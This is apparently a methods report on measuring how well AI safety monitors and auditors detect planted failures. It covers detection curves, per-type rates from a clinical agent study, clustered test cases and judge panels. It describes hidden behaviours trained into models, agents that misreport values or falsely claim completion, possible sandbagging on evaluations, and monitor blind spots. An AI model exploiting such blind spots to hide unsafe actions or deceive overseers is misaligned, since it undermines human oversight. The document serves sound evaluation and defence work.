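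**How often a behaviour appears** is a suitable measure of size when an auditing agent looks for a hidden behaviour in a model. The agent can find the behaviour only if it appears in at least one of the conversations the agent reads, and the formula for random audits gives the probability that it does. With 50 conversations, this probability is 39% for a behaviour that appears 1% of the time and 92% for one that appears 5% of the time. If the agent recognises only half of the instances it reads, its chances of finding the behaviour fall to 22% and 72%. Testers should measure the frequency in the finished model rather than infer it from the training data, because doubling the number of training examples may not double the frequency.

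Some failures have a natural scale of severity. Ghafouri's clinical test included tenfold doses, and a version with doses of 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10 times the correct amount would give a curve of detection rate against dose. The scale doesn't have to be perfect, but the testers need to define it without using the monitor's results. If they call a failure small because the monitor missed it, the curve will rise however the monitor performs.

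**How much of the transcript shows it.** This is the measure in the running example. It has the complication that ten suspicious steps may be easier to notice in a transcript of 20 steps than in one of 500. Kompanets and colleagues had a similar problem, since the visibility of a crack depends on the resolution of the photograph as well as on the crack's length. They added resolution to the model:

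log(POD / (1 − POD)) = b0 + b1 × log(length) + b2 × log(resolution)

The company could replace resolution with the total number of steps in the transcript. This uses the data better than fitting separate curves for short, medium and long transcripts, because each would need about 60 cases of its own.

Harm is a poor measure of a failure's size. A single command that deletes every backup does more damage than 30 steps spent copying harmless files without permission, but it is much harder to spot in a long transcript. In crack inspection, small flaws are usually less dangerous, so engineers can accept missing them. Given two detectors with the same a90, Annis and Gandossi prefer the one with the steeper curve to the one that finds more of the very small cracks, partly because the steeper one is better at telling tolerable flaws from dangerous ones. Small AI failures can be very harmful, so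 finding more of them may be an advantage, provided the false-alarm rate is no higher.

There is a theoretical model that does arrange AI evaluations along a scale of danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, consider tests that try to establish how dangerous an AI system is. They define a test-sensitivity function r(y), the rate at which the tests detect that the system can reach danger level y. If the system's true level is Y, the probability that the tests reveal nothing above a lower level y is

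F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from y to Y

The model assumes that the tests never overestimate the danger. Suppose policymakers want to know when a system has passed level 5, and the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level. For a system at level 10, the chance that the tests fail to show it has passed level 5 is exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%. If the evaluators have few tests for higher levels and the sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of a miss rises to exp(−0.5 − 0.4), or 41%.

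If sensitivity k is constant, this model gives a detection curve in which size is the distance above the threshold. The detection rate reaches 90% at a distance of 2.3/k, which is 4.6 levels for a sensitivity of 0.5 and about 1.2 levels for a sensitivity of 2. But the danger level is a property of the AI system, not of a planted failure. Bova and colleagues also expect sensitivity to fall at high levels if, for instance, systems have incentives to underperform on the tests. Their numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real evaluations. The model is useful mainly as a reminder that good tests at one level can't make up for missing tests at the levels where crossing the threshold would show.

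### A curve design for the monitor

For the invented monitor, whose transcripts have about 100 steps each, the company can measure a failure's size by counting the steps that show the unsafe action. Two people count these steps in every planted failure before the test and settle any disagreements without knowing the monitor's verdicts.

The company needs a rough idea of where the detection rate changes, so it starts with a pilot of 18 failures, three each of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. If the monitor finds nearly all of them, including the single-step ones, the company can skip the curve and run a pass-or-fail test on single-step failures. If the monitor misses most of the 32-step failures, it isn't ready for a demonstration. Otherwise, the company keeps or adjusts the range of steps and writes new failures for the main test.

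Suppose the range is suitable. The main test then has 15 failures of each size, or 90 in total, each in a different transcript. Each size is double the one before, so the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as Annis and Gandossi recommend when the curve depends on the logarithm of size. On the monitor's true curve, the detection rates for these sizes range from 6% to 98%. The company can't test a size with a 3% detection rate, because no failure is shorter than one step, but this matters little for a90.

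Failures of each size should include the same kinds of unsafe action. If all the short failures were leaked passwords and all the long ones were deleted backups, the company couldn't tell from the curve whether length or type affected detection. The company also fixes the monitor's threshold before the test and measures the false-alarm rate on clean transcripts as before.

Scaling Annis and Gandossi's results to this curve gives the following typical values. The true a90 is 12 steps.

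| Planted failures | Failures of each size | Typical a90/95 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 28 steps |
| 90 | 15 | 23 steps |
| 120 | 20 | 21 steps |

The bounds are far above 12 because the monitor's detection rate rises slowly with failure size, so a small uncertainty in the rate produces a large uncertainty in the number of steps.

Before relying on the curve, the company checks the 15 failures that are 32 steps long for signs that the detection rate has a ceiling. If the logistic curve is right, the monitor has only about a 2% chance of missing two or more of them. If the detection rate has a ceiling of 85%, that chance is 73%. Two or more misses are therefore a good reason to fit a curve with a ceiling, or to plant more long failures to test for one.

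If the test gives the typical result for 90 cases, the company can claim at 95% confidence that the monitor finds at least 90% of the listed unsafe actions that take 23 steps or more, assuming that the logistic curve is correct. This is much narrower than the original claim about all unsafe actions. The company would also learn from the fitted curve that its monitor finds roughly one in 17 single-step failures, which it could not tell from the 92% score on the first test. If the agent's real failures are half single-step and half 16-step, the monitor finds about 50% of them, and the company would have to raise the monitor's detection rate on single-step failures before it could claim 90% overall.

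## When detection depends on the type of failure

A detection curve can combine failures of different sizes because size puts them in order, but types of failure have no such order. A monitor's results on leaked passwords don't show how well it detects deleted backups, so testers who want to make claims about both have to plant failures of both types.

### A clinical study with eight types of error

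Detection rates can differ greatly between types of failure, as they did in Ghafouri's study of clinical judges. Two AI agents each attempted 315 tasks twice on a simulated health record server, once with output randomness and once without, for a total of 1,260 runs. Ghafouri kept only the runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and used scripted runs to fill the gaps, mostly for medication orders. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies of the 193 correct runs, covering eight types of error. Six judge models from three families looked for the errors with four different amounts of evidence.

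These are the results when the judges had instructions to check each step. Paired discrimination is in percentage points.

| What the judges saw | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 | 0 | 54% |
| The agent's tool calls as well | 46 | 16 | 39% |
| The record system's responses as well | 81 | 68 | 7% |
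| The agent's reasoning as well | 81 | 59 | 6% |

The record system's responses helped most with misreported values, because without them a judge has nothing to compare a reported value with. The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered paired discrimination on misreported values by 18 points.

When the judges had all the evidence, detection varied widely by type of error. In the table below, an error counts as found if a majority of the judges flagged it. A hallucinated observation is a reported value that contradicts the patient's record. The last column gives the exact lower bound on the majority's detection rate, assuming the cases are independent.

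| Type of error | Planted | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges | Lower 95% bound for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 95% |
| Ignored laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 75% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 84% |
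| Hallucinated observation | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% | 25% |
| False report of completion | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 81% |
| Wrong clinical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| All types | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% | 83% |

The grader and the majority have similar overall detection rates, but the grader misses every skipped check and the majority misses most hallucinated observations. Some judges noticed the hallucinated observations but let them pass. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine whose explanations acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record.

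The majority caught all 18 dose errors, but 18 cases are only enough to support a detection rate of at least about 85%. Exposing a blind spot takes far fewer cases than showing a high detection rate. The grader caught none of the 38 skipped checks, which puts the upper 95% bound on its detection rate for them under 8%. Ten cases with no detections would already have put that bound below 26%.

Combining detectors can hide a weak type as well. Ghafouri reports that the checker and the majority together find 97% of the errors. For every type except hallucinated observations, one of the two finds 100% of the errors, so all the misses must be hallucinated observations, and the combination finds only about 80% of that type.

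Detection rates can also vary within a type of failure. Mohammadi's step-checking judge found all 200 faults across four types and 48 of 50 early stops, but only 9 of 50 invented promises to the customer. The promises came in four wordings. The judge caught all 8 promises that used one wording, an apology with a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 that used the other three. Its 18% detection rate for invented promises therefore depends almost entirely on how often the voucher wording appeared.

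### Detection by level of harm

Ghafouri also rated each error's potential harm by rule on a four-level scale, without clinician review. The highest level, which covers permanent harm and death, contains 12 of the 416 errors: nine tenfold overdoses, two ignored laboratory results and one wrong code.

Five of the six judges missed none of the 12 overdoses. The published bootstrap interval for their miss rate is 0% to 0%, because the bootstrap fails when there are no misses. The exact lower bound on their detection rate is 78%. The sixth judge, MedGemma, missed four. Its bootstrap interval for the miss rate, 8% to 67%, is close to the exact interval, 10% to 65%.

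Averaged over the judges, paired discrimination was 16 points higher on the gravest errors than on the rest (interval 7 to 24 points). Ghafouri gives a p-value of 0.993, which seems to come from a one-sided test of the opposite prediction. But nine of the 12 gravest errors are overdoses, and the judges detect dose errors well in general. The other nine dose errors are tenfold underdoses, one level lower on the harm scale. The six judges gave 54 verdicts on each group. They missed four overdoses and, judging by their average over all dose errors, four underdoses, so they did equally well on dose errors at both levels of harm.

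Ghafouri treats the comparison as exploratory and warns that there are too few grave errors to support broader conclusions. A judge that detects 85% of such errors would still catch all 12 about one time in seven. Separating the effect of severity from the effect of error type would require grave and mild versions of several types. Ghafouri's rules allow wrong-patient errors and false reports of completion to be rated at the highest severity level, but the 12 grave errors include neither.

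Drug trials have a similar problem with deaths, which may be too rare to test on their own. The US drug regulator's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022) suggests counting deaths as part of a combined outcome and also planning a separate secondary analysis of them. Testers of a monitor can address the problem more simply by planting more of the most serious failures.

### Showing that every type exceeds the target

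Suppose the invented company divides its list of unsafe actions into eight types and wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that its monitor finds more than 90% of each. It can plant 29 failures of each type, 232 in all, and pass the monitor only if it finds every one. None of the eight tests has to be stricter than it would be if run alone.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proves this for any product that must meet several standards, such as upholstery fabric that has to be strong, colourfast and fire-resistant. If the claim is false, at least one type has a detection rate of 90% or lower. The monitor passes the test for that type at most 4.7% of the time, so it passes all eight tests at most 4.7% of the time, whether or not the tests are independent of each other.

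The worst case is a monitor that finds exactly 90% of one type of failure and 100% of the other seven, which passes 4.7% of the time. A monitor that finds exactly 90% of every type passes about once in 40 billion tests.

But good monitors rarely pass either. A monitor that detects 99% of failures of every type has only a 10% chance of finding all 232. The FDA gives a milder example from drug trials. A trial that must succeed on two independent measures, with an 80% chance on each, has a 64% chance of success overall. The FDA advises caution about requiring success on more than two.

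Relaxing the individual tests would help good monitors pass. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), a paper on p-hacking (trying many analyses and reporting the ones that succeed), notes that when all tests must succeed, researchers may loosen each one to offset the low chance of success. FDA rejects even a small increase in each test's allowed false positive rate, from 5% to 6% or 7%. FDA has the better argument for a safety claim, because if the company planted only 22 failures of each type, which gives 90% confidence per test, the worst-case monitor would pass 9.8% of the time.

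The company can instead give good monitors a better chance of passing by planting more failures and allowing some misses. For online experiments that must succeed on every measure, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) likewise recommends keeping the usual significance level and designing each test for a higher chance of success. To fail a good monitor at most 10% of the time across eight failure types, the company can divide the 10% by eight and aim for a 98.75% chance of passing on each type. For a monitor with a 99% detection rate, this requires 76 planted failures per type.

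| Failures per type | Misses allowed per type | Total | Chance of passing all eight at a true rate of 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 232 | 1% | 10% |
| 46 | 1 | 368 | 12% | 52% |
| 61 | 2 | 488 | 35% | 83% |
| 76 | 3 | 608 | 58% | 94% |

### Listing the types that passed

The company may prefer to test all eight types and publish a list of those that passed. This claim needs stricter tests. Suppose the monitor finds exactly 90% of every type, so that no type belongs on the list. With 29 failures of each, every type has a 4.7% chance of getting on the list by luck, and the chance that at least one does is

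1 − (1 − 0.047)⁸ = 32%

If every failure type has to pass before the evaluators claim a high detection rate, a single weak type that fails is enough to prevent a false claim. Listing the types that pass is riskier, because each weak type could pass by chance and be listed wrongly.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni method, which divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of tests. With eight types, each is tested at the 0.625% level. This takes 49 failures per type with no misses, or 392 in all, because a monitor that finds 90% of a type has a 0.57% chance (0.9^49) of finding all 49. The chance of any false entry on the list is then at most 8 × 0.57%, or 4.6%. A monitor that finds 99% of every type gets about five of the eight types onto the list on average.

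The Holm method is never worse than Bonferroni and sometimes better. The company ranks the types from the strongest result to the weakest and tests the first at 5% divided by eight, the next at 5% divided by seven, and so on, stopping at the first type that doesn't pass its test. Suppose the monitor finds all 49 failures of seven types and 48 of the eighth. A monitor with a 90% detection rate would do at least that well on the eighth type 3.7% of the time. That is above Bonferroni's limit of 5% divided by eight, but Holm tests the last type at the full 5%, so all eight types go on the list.

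The company can also fix the order of the types before the test. Each type then needs only 29 failures, but the company has to stop at the first type the monitor fails. This is valid because a weak type can get onto the list only if the monitor passes the first weak type in the order, which has at most a 4.7% chance. But one unlucky miss early on excludes all the later types, so a monitor that finds 99% of every type gets an average of only 2.7 types onto the list.

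If the cases were independent, the results for the majority of Ghafouri's judges would demonstrate a 90% detection rate for wrong patients, wrong units and wrong codes, even after a Bonferroni correction for testing several types of failure. The majority also found every dose error, but there were too few dose errors to demonstrate the same rate.

### One figure for all types

A company that wants to publish a single figure can report the result for the worst type. By the same reasoning as Berger's, the lowest of the eight separate 95% bounds is a valid 95% bound for whichever type the monitor finds hardest. For Ghafouri's majority, that bound is 25%. The lowest score is less reliable than the lowest bound, because at least one of eight small samples is likely to score below the monitor's true rate by chance. If a monitor detects 95% of failures of every type and the company plants 29 failures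 of each type, the lowest score will be below 90% in 79% of tests.

The worst type may also be very rare, in which case an average can be more useful for predicting how many failures get through:

average detection rate = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈d₈

Each d is the detection rate for one type of failure, and each w is that type's share of real failures. Computer engineers use this approach when they inject faults into systems that should tolerate them. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) links the results of the injections to how faults occur. *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* (Cukier, Arlat and Powell, 1998) studies how to estimate the overall rate after dividing the possible faults into classes and sampling from each.

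If the company draws its planted failures at random from the real mix, it needs only 29 in total to demonstrate an average detection rate above 90%. But a monitor that always misses a type that makes up 5% of real failures, and finds everything else, would pass that test 23% of the time. If the company instead plants 29 of each type and the monitor finds all 232, the lower bound on the average is 98.7% when all types are equally common. The bound is only 94% when one type makes up 60% of real failures, because just 29 of the planted failures are of that type.

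The average is only as accurate as the shares used to weight it. Mohammadi's step-checking judge found 86% of the planted faults, which were split evenly among six types. If half of the real faults were early stops and half were invented promises, its average would be 57%. Mohammadi also ran a real agent on 60 tasks and found 13 faulty runs, all of them early stops. However, the rules that labelled the runs can't detect invented promises or wrong tools, so they would have recorded none of either however often they occurred. The 13 runs therefore don't justify giving early stops a weight of 100%.

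In Ghafouri's 1,260 original runs, missing laboratory checks were among the most common problems. If they made up 40% of real errors, the grader's detection rate would fall from 91% to 60%.

An average also gives equal weight to minor and serious failures unless the company multiplies each type's share by a measure of harm. The FDA has the same concern about trial outcomes that combine several events, because a drug may mainly prevent the least serious one. It therefore wants trial reports to include results for each event alongside the combined result.

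### Sharing information between types

Hierarchical models offer a compromise between estimating a separate detection rate for each of the eight failure types and estimating one average rate. They treat the types' detection rates as draws from a shared distribution, so results on one type influence the estimates for the others, which is called partial pooling. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies partial pooling to benchmark tasks, where it reduces the noise from tasks with few questions. The shared distribution is usually a beta distribution, which has the same effect as adding some extra hits and misses to each type's results.

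Suppose testers have Ghafouri's results for every type except hallucinated observations. The majority found 95% of those errors, so the testers choose a shared distribution worth 19 hits and 1 miss. After n new cases, their estimate for the remaining type is

(19 + hits) / (20 + n)

If evaluators plant five hallucinated observations and the judges find two, the estimated detection rate is 84%. Even after all 60 cases, the estimate is 50%, although the judges found only 21, or 35%. Under the same distribution, evaluators could report a 95% lower limit of 85% for a new type of failure without planting any examples of it.

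A full hierarchical model would estimate the shared distribution from all eight types. The poor result on hallucinated observations would widen the distribution and weaken its influence on each estimate. But eight types provide little information about the distribution's shape, and the model still assumes that the testers have no reason to expect one type to be harder than another. Testers can compare the pooled model with separate estimates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five laboratory tasks, fitted both kinds of model and chose a pooled one by checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit.

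Partial pooling is useful for deciding which types need more planted failures. It is a poor basis for claiming that the monitor finds more than 90% of every type, because high detection rates on other types raise the estimate for a type the monitor detects less reliably.

### Types that nobody planted

None of these methods tests a type that is missing from the list. If a share u of real failures is of other types, and the monitor finds a share d of the listed ones, its overall detection rate could be as low as

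(1 − u) × d

If a company detects 95% of failures of the types on its list, and 10% of real failures fall outside that list, it can be sure of detecting only 85.5% overall. To be sure of 90%, it would need to know that no more than about 5% of real failures fall outside the list.

Ordinary runs sometimes reveal a type of error that the planted set omitted. Ghafouri's checker flagged nine of the 587 runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In each, the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. The planted skipped checks all involved an order, so none of the eight planted types covered this error. The planted set also omitted combinations of errors, since every faulty copy had exactly one.

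Guessing which types will be difficult is unreliable too. Ghafouri expected the judges to find missing steps more easily than wrong values, but the opposite was generally true. The company could ask people who haven't seen its list to write unsafe actions, then count how many fit none of the eight types. That would give a rough idea of how incomplete the list is, although only for failures that people can think of.

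## When planted cases are not independent

Engineers often save time by making several planted failures from one idea. Suppose the invented company's engineers need 30 planted failures to test its monitor, so they write ten unsafe actions and put each into three similar transcripts. If the monitor misses an action in one transcript, it will probably miss that action in the other two. The 30 results therefore provide less evidence than results from 30 separately written failures would.

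A group of cases that share a source like this is a cluster. The source can be a template, a base task, a planted behaviour, or a single transcript on which the testers run the detector many times. The within-cluster correlation, r, measures how strongly the results in a cluster go together. At r = 0 the cases are independent, and at r = 1 the detector either finds every case in a cluster or misses them all. If a detector misses a share q of failures, the chance that it misses a second case in a cluster after missing the first is

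q + r(1 − q)

For a monitor that misses 10% of failures, this chance is 10% if the cases are independent and 55% if r is 0.5.

Clustering makes the overall score vary more from test to test. If each cluster has m cases, the variance of the score increases by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. With r at 0.5, the company's clusters of three have a design effect of 2, so its 30 cases are equivalent to about 15 independent ones. If the monitor finds all 30, the lower 95% bound on its detection rate is 90.5% when the company ignores the clusters and about 82% when it uses the effective sample size of 15.

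### What 896 audits are worth

The loss of evidence can be far greater in larger evaluations. To build AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They used four training recipes for each behaviour, producing 56 models. An AI investigator then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

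The 64 audits of each behaviour form a cluster. At an assumed r of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.5, or 32.5, so the 896 audits are equivalent to about 28 independent cases.

Measurements on other AI agents suggest that an r of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which ran most of its agents 64 times on each question, found an r of 0.30 to 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.50 to 0.71 on another. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, reports 0.48 from a pilot. These figures describe how consistently agents succeed at tasks, so they may not apply to audits. At an r of 0.30, the 896 audits would be equivalent to 45 independent cases, and at 0.77, to only 18.

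AuditBench's results leave little doubt that the audits are clustered by behaviour. With only ordinary chat tools, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of audits. If the audits were independent, it would have found each behaviour in about 23 of 64 audits, and rarely in more than 31. It found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64, and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64. Even if the other 13 behaviours had been equally easy to find, the animal welfare result would put r at about 0.11, and the 896 audits would count as roughly 115 independent cases.

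### These 14 behaviours or behaviours in general

The effect of clustering depends on the claim. If the claim is about these 14 behaviours in these 56 models, the only uncertainty comes from the investigator's success varying between audits of the same model, and more audits reduce it. At an r of 0.5, the margin of error on the 35.5% is then at most about 2 percentage points. If the claim is about hidden behaviours in general, the choice of behaviours adds uncertainty, and the margin is about 18 points. That wider claim also requires the 14 behaviours to resemble a random sample of all the behaviours it covers.

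| Design | Audits | Effective sample size at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 behaviours, 4 audits each (one per model) | 56 | 22 |
| 14 behaviours, 64 audits each | 896 | 28 |
| 14 behaviours, 128 audits each | 1,792 | 28 |
| 28 behaviours, 32 audits each | 896 | 54 |

The effective sample size can't exceed the number of clusters divided by r, which is 28 here, so doubling the number of audits per model would add almost no support for the general claim. Spreading the same number of audits over twice as many behaviours would nearly double the effective sample size.

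The same distinction applies to comparisons between tools. The best tool increased the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%. It uses a second model to write varied openings, which the audited model continues as raw text outside the chat format. Since every tool faced the same models, testers can analyse the difference in success rate for each of the 14 behaviours, which removes the effect of some behaviours being easier for every tool. But these differences can also vary a lot. When the investigator received summaries from Petri, an automated tool that probes models in long conversations, its successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 on deferring to users but fell from 60 to 37 on animal welfare. Petri could look helpful or harmful depending on which behaviours were tested.

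The training recipe also made a large difference. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then learned to imitate evasive answers. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of these models, and with the best tool it succeeded in 86.6%. Other models had learned from example conversations, and their training had also penalised confessions. The investigator's average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

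Four recipes are too few to support a claim about recipes in general, so it is better to report a separate detection rate for each. Doing so loses little precision. Each recipe has 224 audits spread over all 14 behaviours, and at an r of 0.5 these give about as much information as 26 independent cases, which is almost as much as all 896 audits give together.

### New cases or repeated runs

A monitor built on a language model can give different verdicts on the same transcript. If the company will run its monitor once per transcript in ordinary use, a test with one run per planted failure already accounts for this randomness. Repeated runs can show whether the monitor misses the same failures each time. A detection rate of 90% could mean that the monitor always catches the same 90% of failures and never catches the rest, in which case r is 1. It could also mean that each failure has a 90%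 chance of being caught on any run, in which case r is 0. Running the monitor twice and counting an alarm on either run as a detection would raise the rate to 99% in the second case but leave it at 90% in the first.

Mustahsan and colleagues therefore regard a high r as a sign of a reliable agent. For the size of a test it is bad news, because repeats add less. They give the variance of a score from n cases with T runs each as

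variance = B/n + W/(nT)

where B is the variance between cases, W is the variance between runs on the same case, and r = B/(B + W). For a fixed total of nT runs, the second term stays the same, so the variance is lowest with as many cases as possible and one run each. In an example where B is five times W, Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 cases with 4 runs each have a 68% lower standard error than 10 cases with 40 runs each.

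The same paper recommends an error-bar formula that treats every run as independent. With 64 runs per question and an r of 0.5, those error bars would be too narrow by a factor of 5.7 for a claim about questions in general.

One run per case is the best design only if new cases are free. If a planted failure costs more to write than to run, the best number of runs per case is

√[ (1 − r)/r × cost of a new case / cost of a run ]

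*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies this rule to coding problems with a low W, and finds that running a problem more than once is worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Five runs per problem would be best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run.

Suppose the invented company has $3,000, each planted failure costs $50 to write and check, and each run of the monitor costs $2. If r is 0.5, the company has these choices.

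| Runs per failure | Planted failures | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 2 | 55 | 110 | 73 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 83 |
| 10 | 42 | 420 | 76 |
| 20 | 33 | 660 | 63 |

Using slightly more or fewer runs per case than the best number makes little difference. The company needs to run at least some cases more than once to estimate r. If the monitor is nearly deterministic, with an r of 0.9, the best number falls to one or two runs.

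A variant of an existing case is usually more useful than an exact repeat but less useful than a new case. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance on a multiple-choice benchmark, and the method allocated its budget to new questions until they ran out, then to new wordings of the prompt. Better allocation can make estimates considerably more precise. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided a budget of 1,100 outputs between coding tasks and repeats, and got narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 31%.

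### Calculating a bound from clustered results

Testers can avoid estimating r by resampling whole clusters. *ClawsBench* averages the runs on each task and bootstraps the averages, so it redraws whole tasks instead of single runs. Ghafouri also resampled by task in the clinical study. When a test samples both cases and auditors, testers can resample both together. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 104 audits of 22 research records and reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.59, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.77.

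This method needs many clusters because its intervals are too narrow when there are few. With 14 clusters of equal size, the interval is typically about 13% narrower than the standard small-sample interval calculated from the cluster averages, and with five clusters it is about 37% narrower. Like the ordinary bootstrap, the method also fails after a perfect score, because the interval then runs from 100% to 100%. If a monitor misses every case from one template in ten and catches all the others, a test with 14 templates has a 23% chance of including none of the missed templates and producing that interval.

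The beta-binomial model takes a different approach. It gives each cluster its own detection rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean μ is the overall detection rate and whose spread depends on r. Once a detector has found j cases in a cluster without a miss, its chance of finding the next one is

(μ(1 − r) + jr) / (1 − r + jr)

If a monitor has a 90% detection rate and r is 0.5, it has a 90% chance of finding the first case in a cluster, a 95% chance of finding the second if it found the first, and a 96.7% chance of finding the third if it found both. Multiplying these gives an 82.7% chance of finding all three. The monitor therefore has a 15% chance of finding all 30 cases in the company's ten clusters, compared with 4% for 30 independent cases.

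The model also shows how many clusters a zero-miss plan needs for a 90% target at 95% confidence, again with r at 0.5.

| Cases per template | Templates needed | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 5 | 13 | 65 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

These savings in templates depend on the assumption that detection rates follow a beta distribution across templates, and ten templates are far too few to check it. Suppose a monitor finds every case from nine in every eleven templates and 45% of the cases from the other two. Its detection rate is still 90% and its r still 0.5, but it passes the plan with ten templates of ten cases 13% of the time, compared with 5% under the beta distribution.

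The value of r is also hard to estimate from few clusters. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on the same business tasks and recorded when they damaged a database. Across 100 combinations of model and task, r was 0.21. In an earlier set of 13 combinations that had produced damage, the results varied less than independent runs would, so the estimated variance between combinations was negative and the software set r to zero. Khurdi rightly treats this as a failure to detect clustering, not as proof of independence. A company that accepted the zero would count every run as a new case. A test with a perfect score gives no information about r because it has no misses.

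A company that doesn't want to assume a value for r can use the ordinary zero-miss plan with 29 templates and require a hit on every case. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% or lower then passes at most 4.7% of the time, however strongly the cases within a template are correlated. By the same reasoning, an investigator that found the hidden behaviour in all 896 AuditBench audits would demonstrate a detection rate of only about 81% for behaviours in general, because the audits cover just 14 behaviours.

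### Several inspectors on the same flaws

Crack inspection has the same problem when several people examine one set of specimens. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) asked five inspectors to look for 105 simulated cracks in X-ray images of a weld. Each inspector did this twice, about a week apart, which produced 1,050 hits and misses in total.

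Their model estimates how deep a crack must be for an inspector to detect it, and how much each source contributes to the variation in that depth.

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (microns) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Between cracks | 14.9 | 11.3 to 20.2 |
| Between inspectors | 4.1 | 1.6 to 16.1 |
| Particular pairs of crack and inspector | 0.8 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Between viewings by the same inspector | 2.1 | 1.2 to 3.6 |

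Most of the variation came from differences between the cracks, so the inspectors tended to miss the same ones. At a depth where inspectors find half the cracks, these estimates imply a correlation of about 0.73 between two inspectors' verdicts on the same crack. Five inspectors examining one such crack then provide about as much information as one inspector examining 1.3 independent cracks.

The estimate for inspectors is very uncertain because there were only five. The study may also understate how much inspectors differ in practice. In an early trial, inspectors adjusted the display themselves and missed far more flaws, so Xia and colleagues fixed the display settings and started again. In *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation*, Parker, Koshti and colleagues (2022) warn that differences between inspectors may be as large as differences between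 flaws.

NASA needs results that apply to inspectors it has not tested, because designers of most of its crewed spacecraft rely on standard flaw sizes that qualified inspectors should be able to find. Parker and colleagues therefore recommend testing at least ten inspectors, chosen at random where possible, on the same flaws. Their analysis estimates a90/95 for each inspector separately, then uses the average and spread of those estimates to calculate a flaw size at which 90% of inspectors should achieve 90/95. Among earlier studies, one from 1973 used 420 flaws but only five to seven inspectors per method, while the data from an Air Force study covered 98 inspectors and 52 flaws.

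A company that tests one fixed monitor doesn't need a sample of monitors. But a company that relies on human reviewers and wants to make a claim about reviewers in general needs to test enough reviewers as well as enough planted failures.

### Judge models that make the same mistakes

A panel of judge models that votes on each case is a single detector. If nine judges examine 29 planted failures, the test has 29 results, not 261. The panel may still be a better detector than any of its members if the judges make different mistakes.

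The formula for effective sample size applies to judges as well as cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 independent votes.

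All nine judges were wrong together on 51 questions, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy Kohli predicted for independent judges.

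Other panels have similar correlations. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 judge configurations for labelling products were worth about 2.6 independent votes, with an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a panel with few effective votes can be useful. *RoPoLL* (2026) found correlations between judges' scores of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, where the reference answers came from a language model. These are not directly comparable with correlations between errors, because judges who are all correct also give similar scores.

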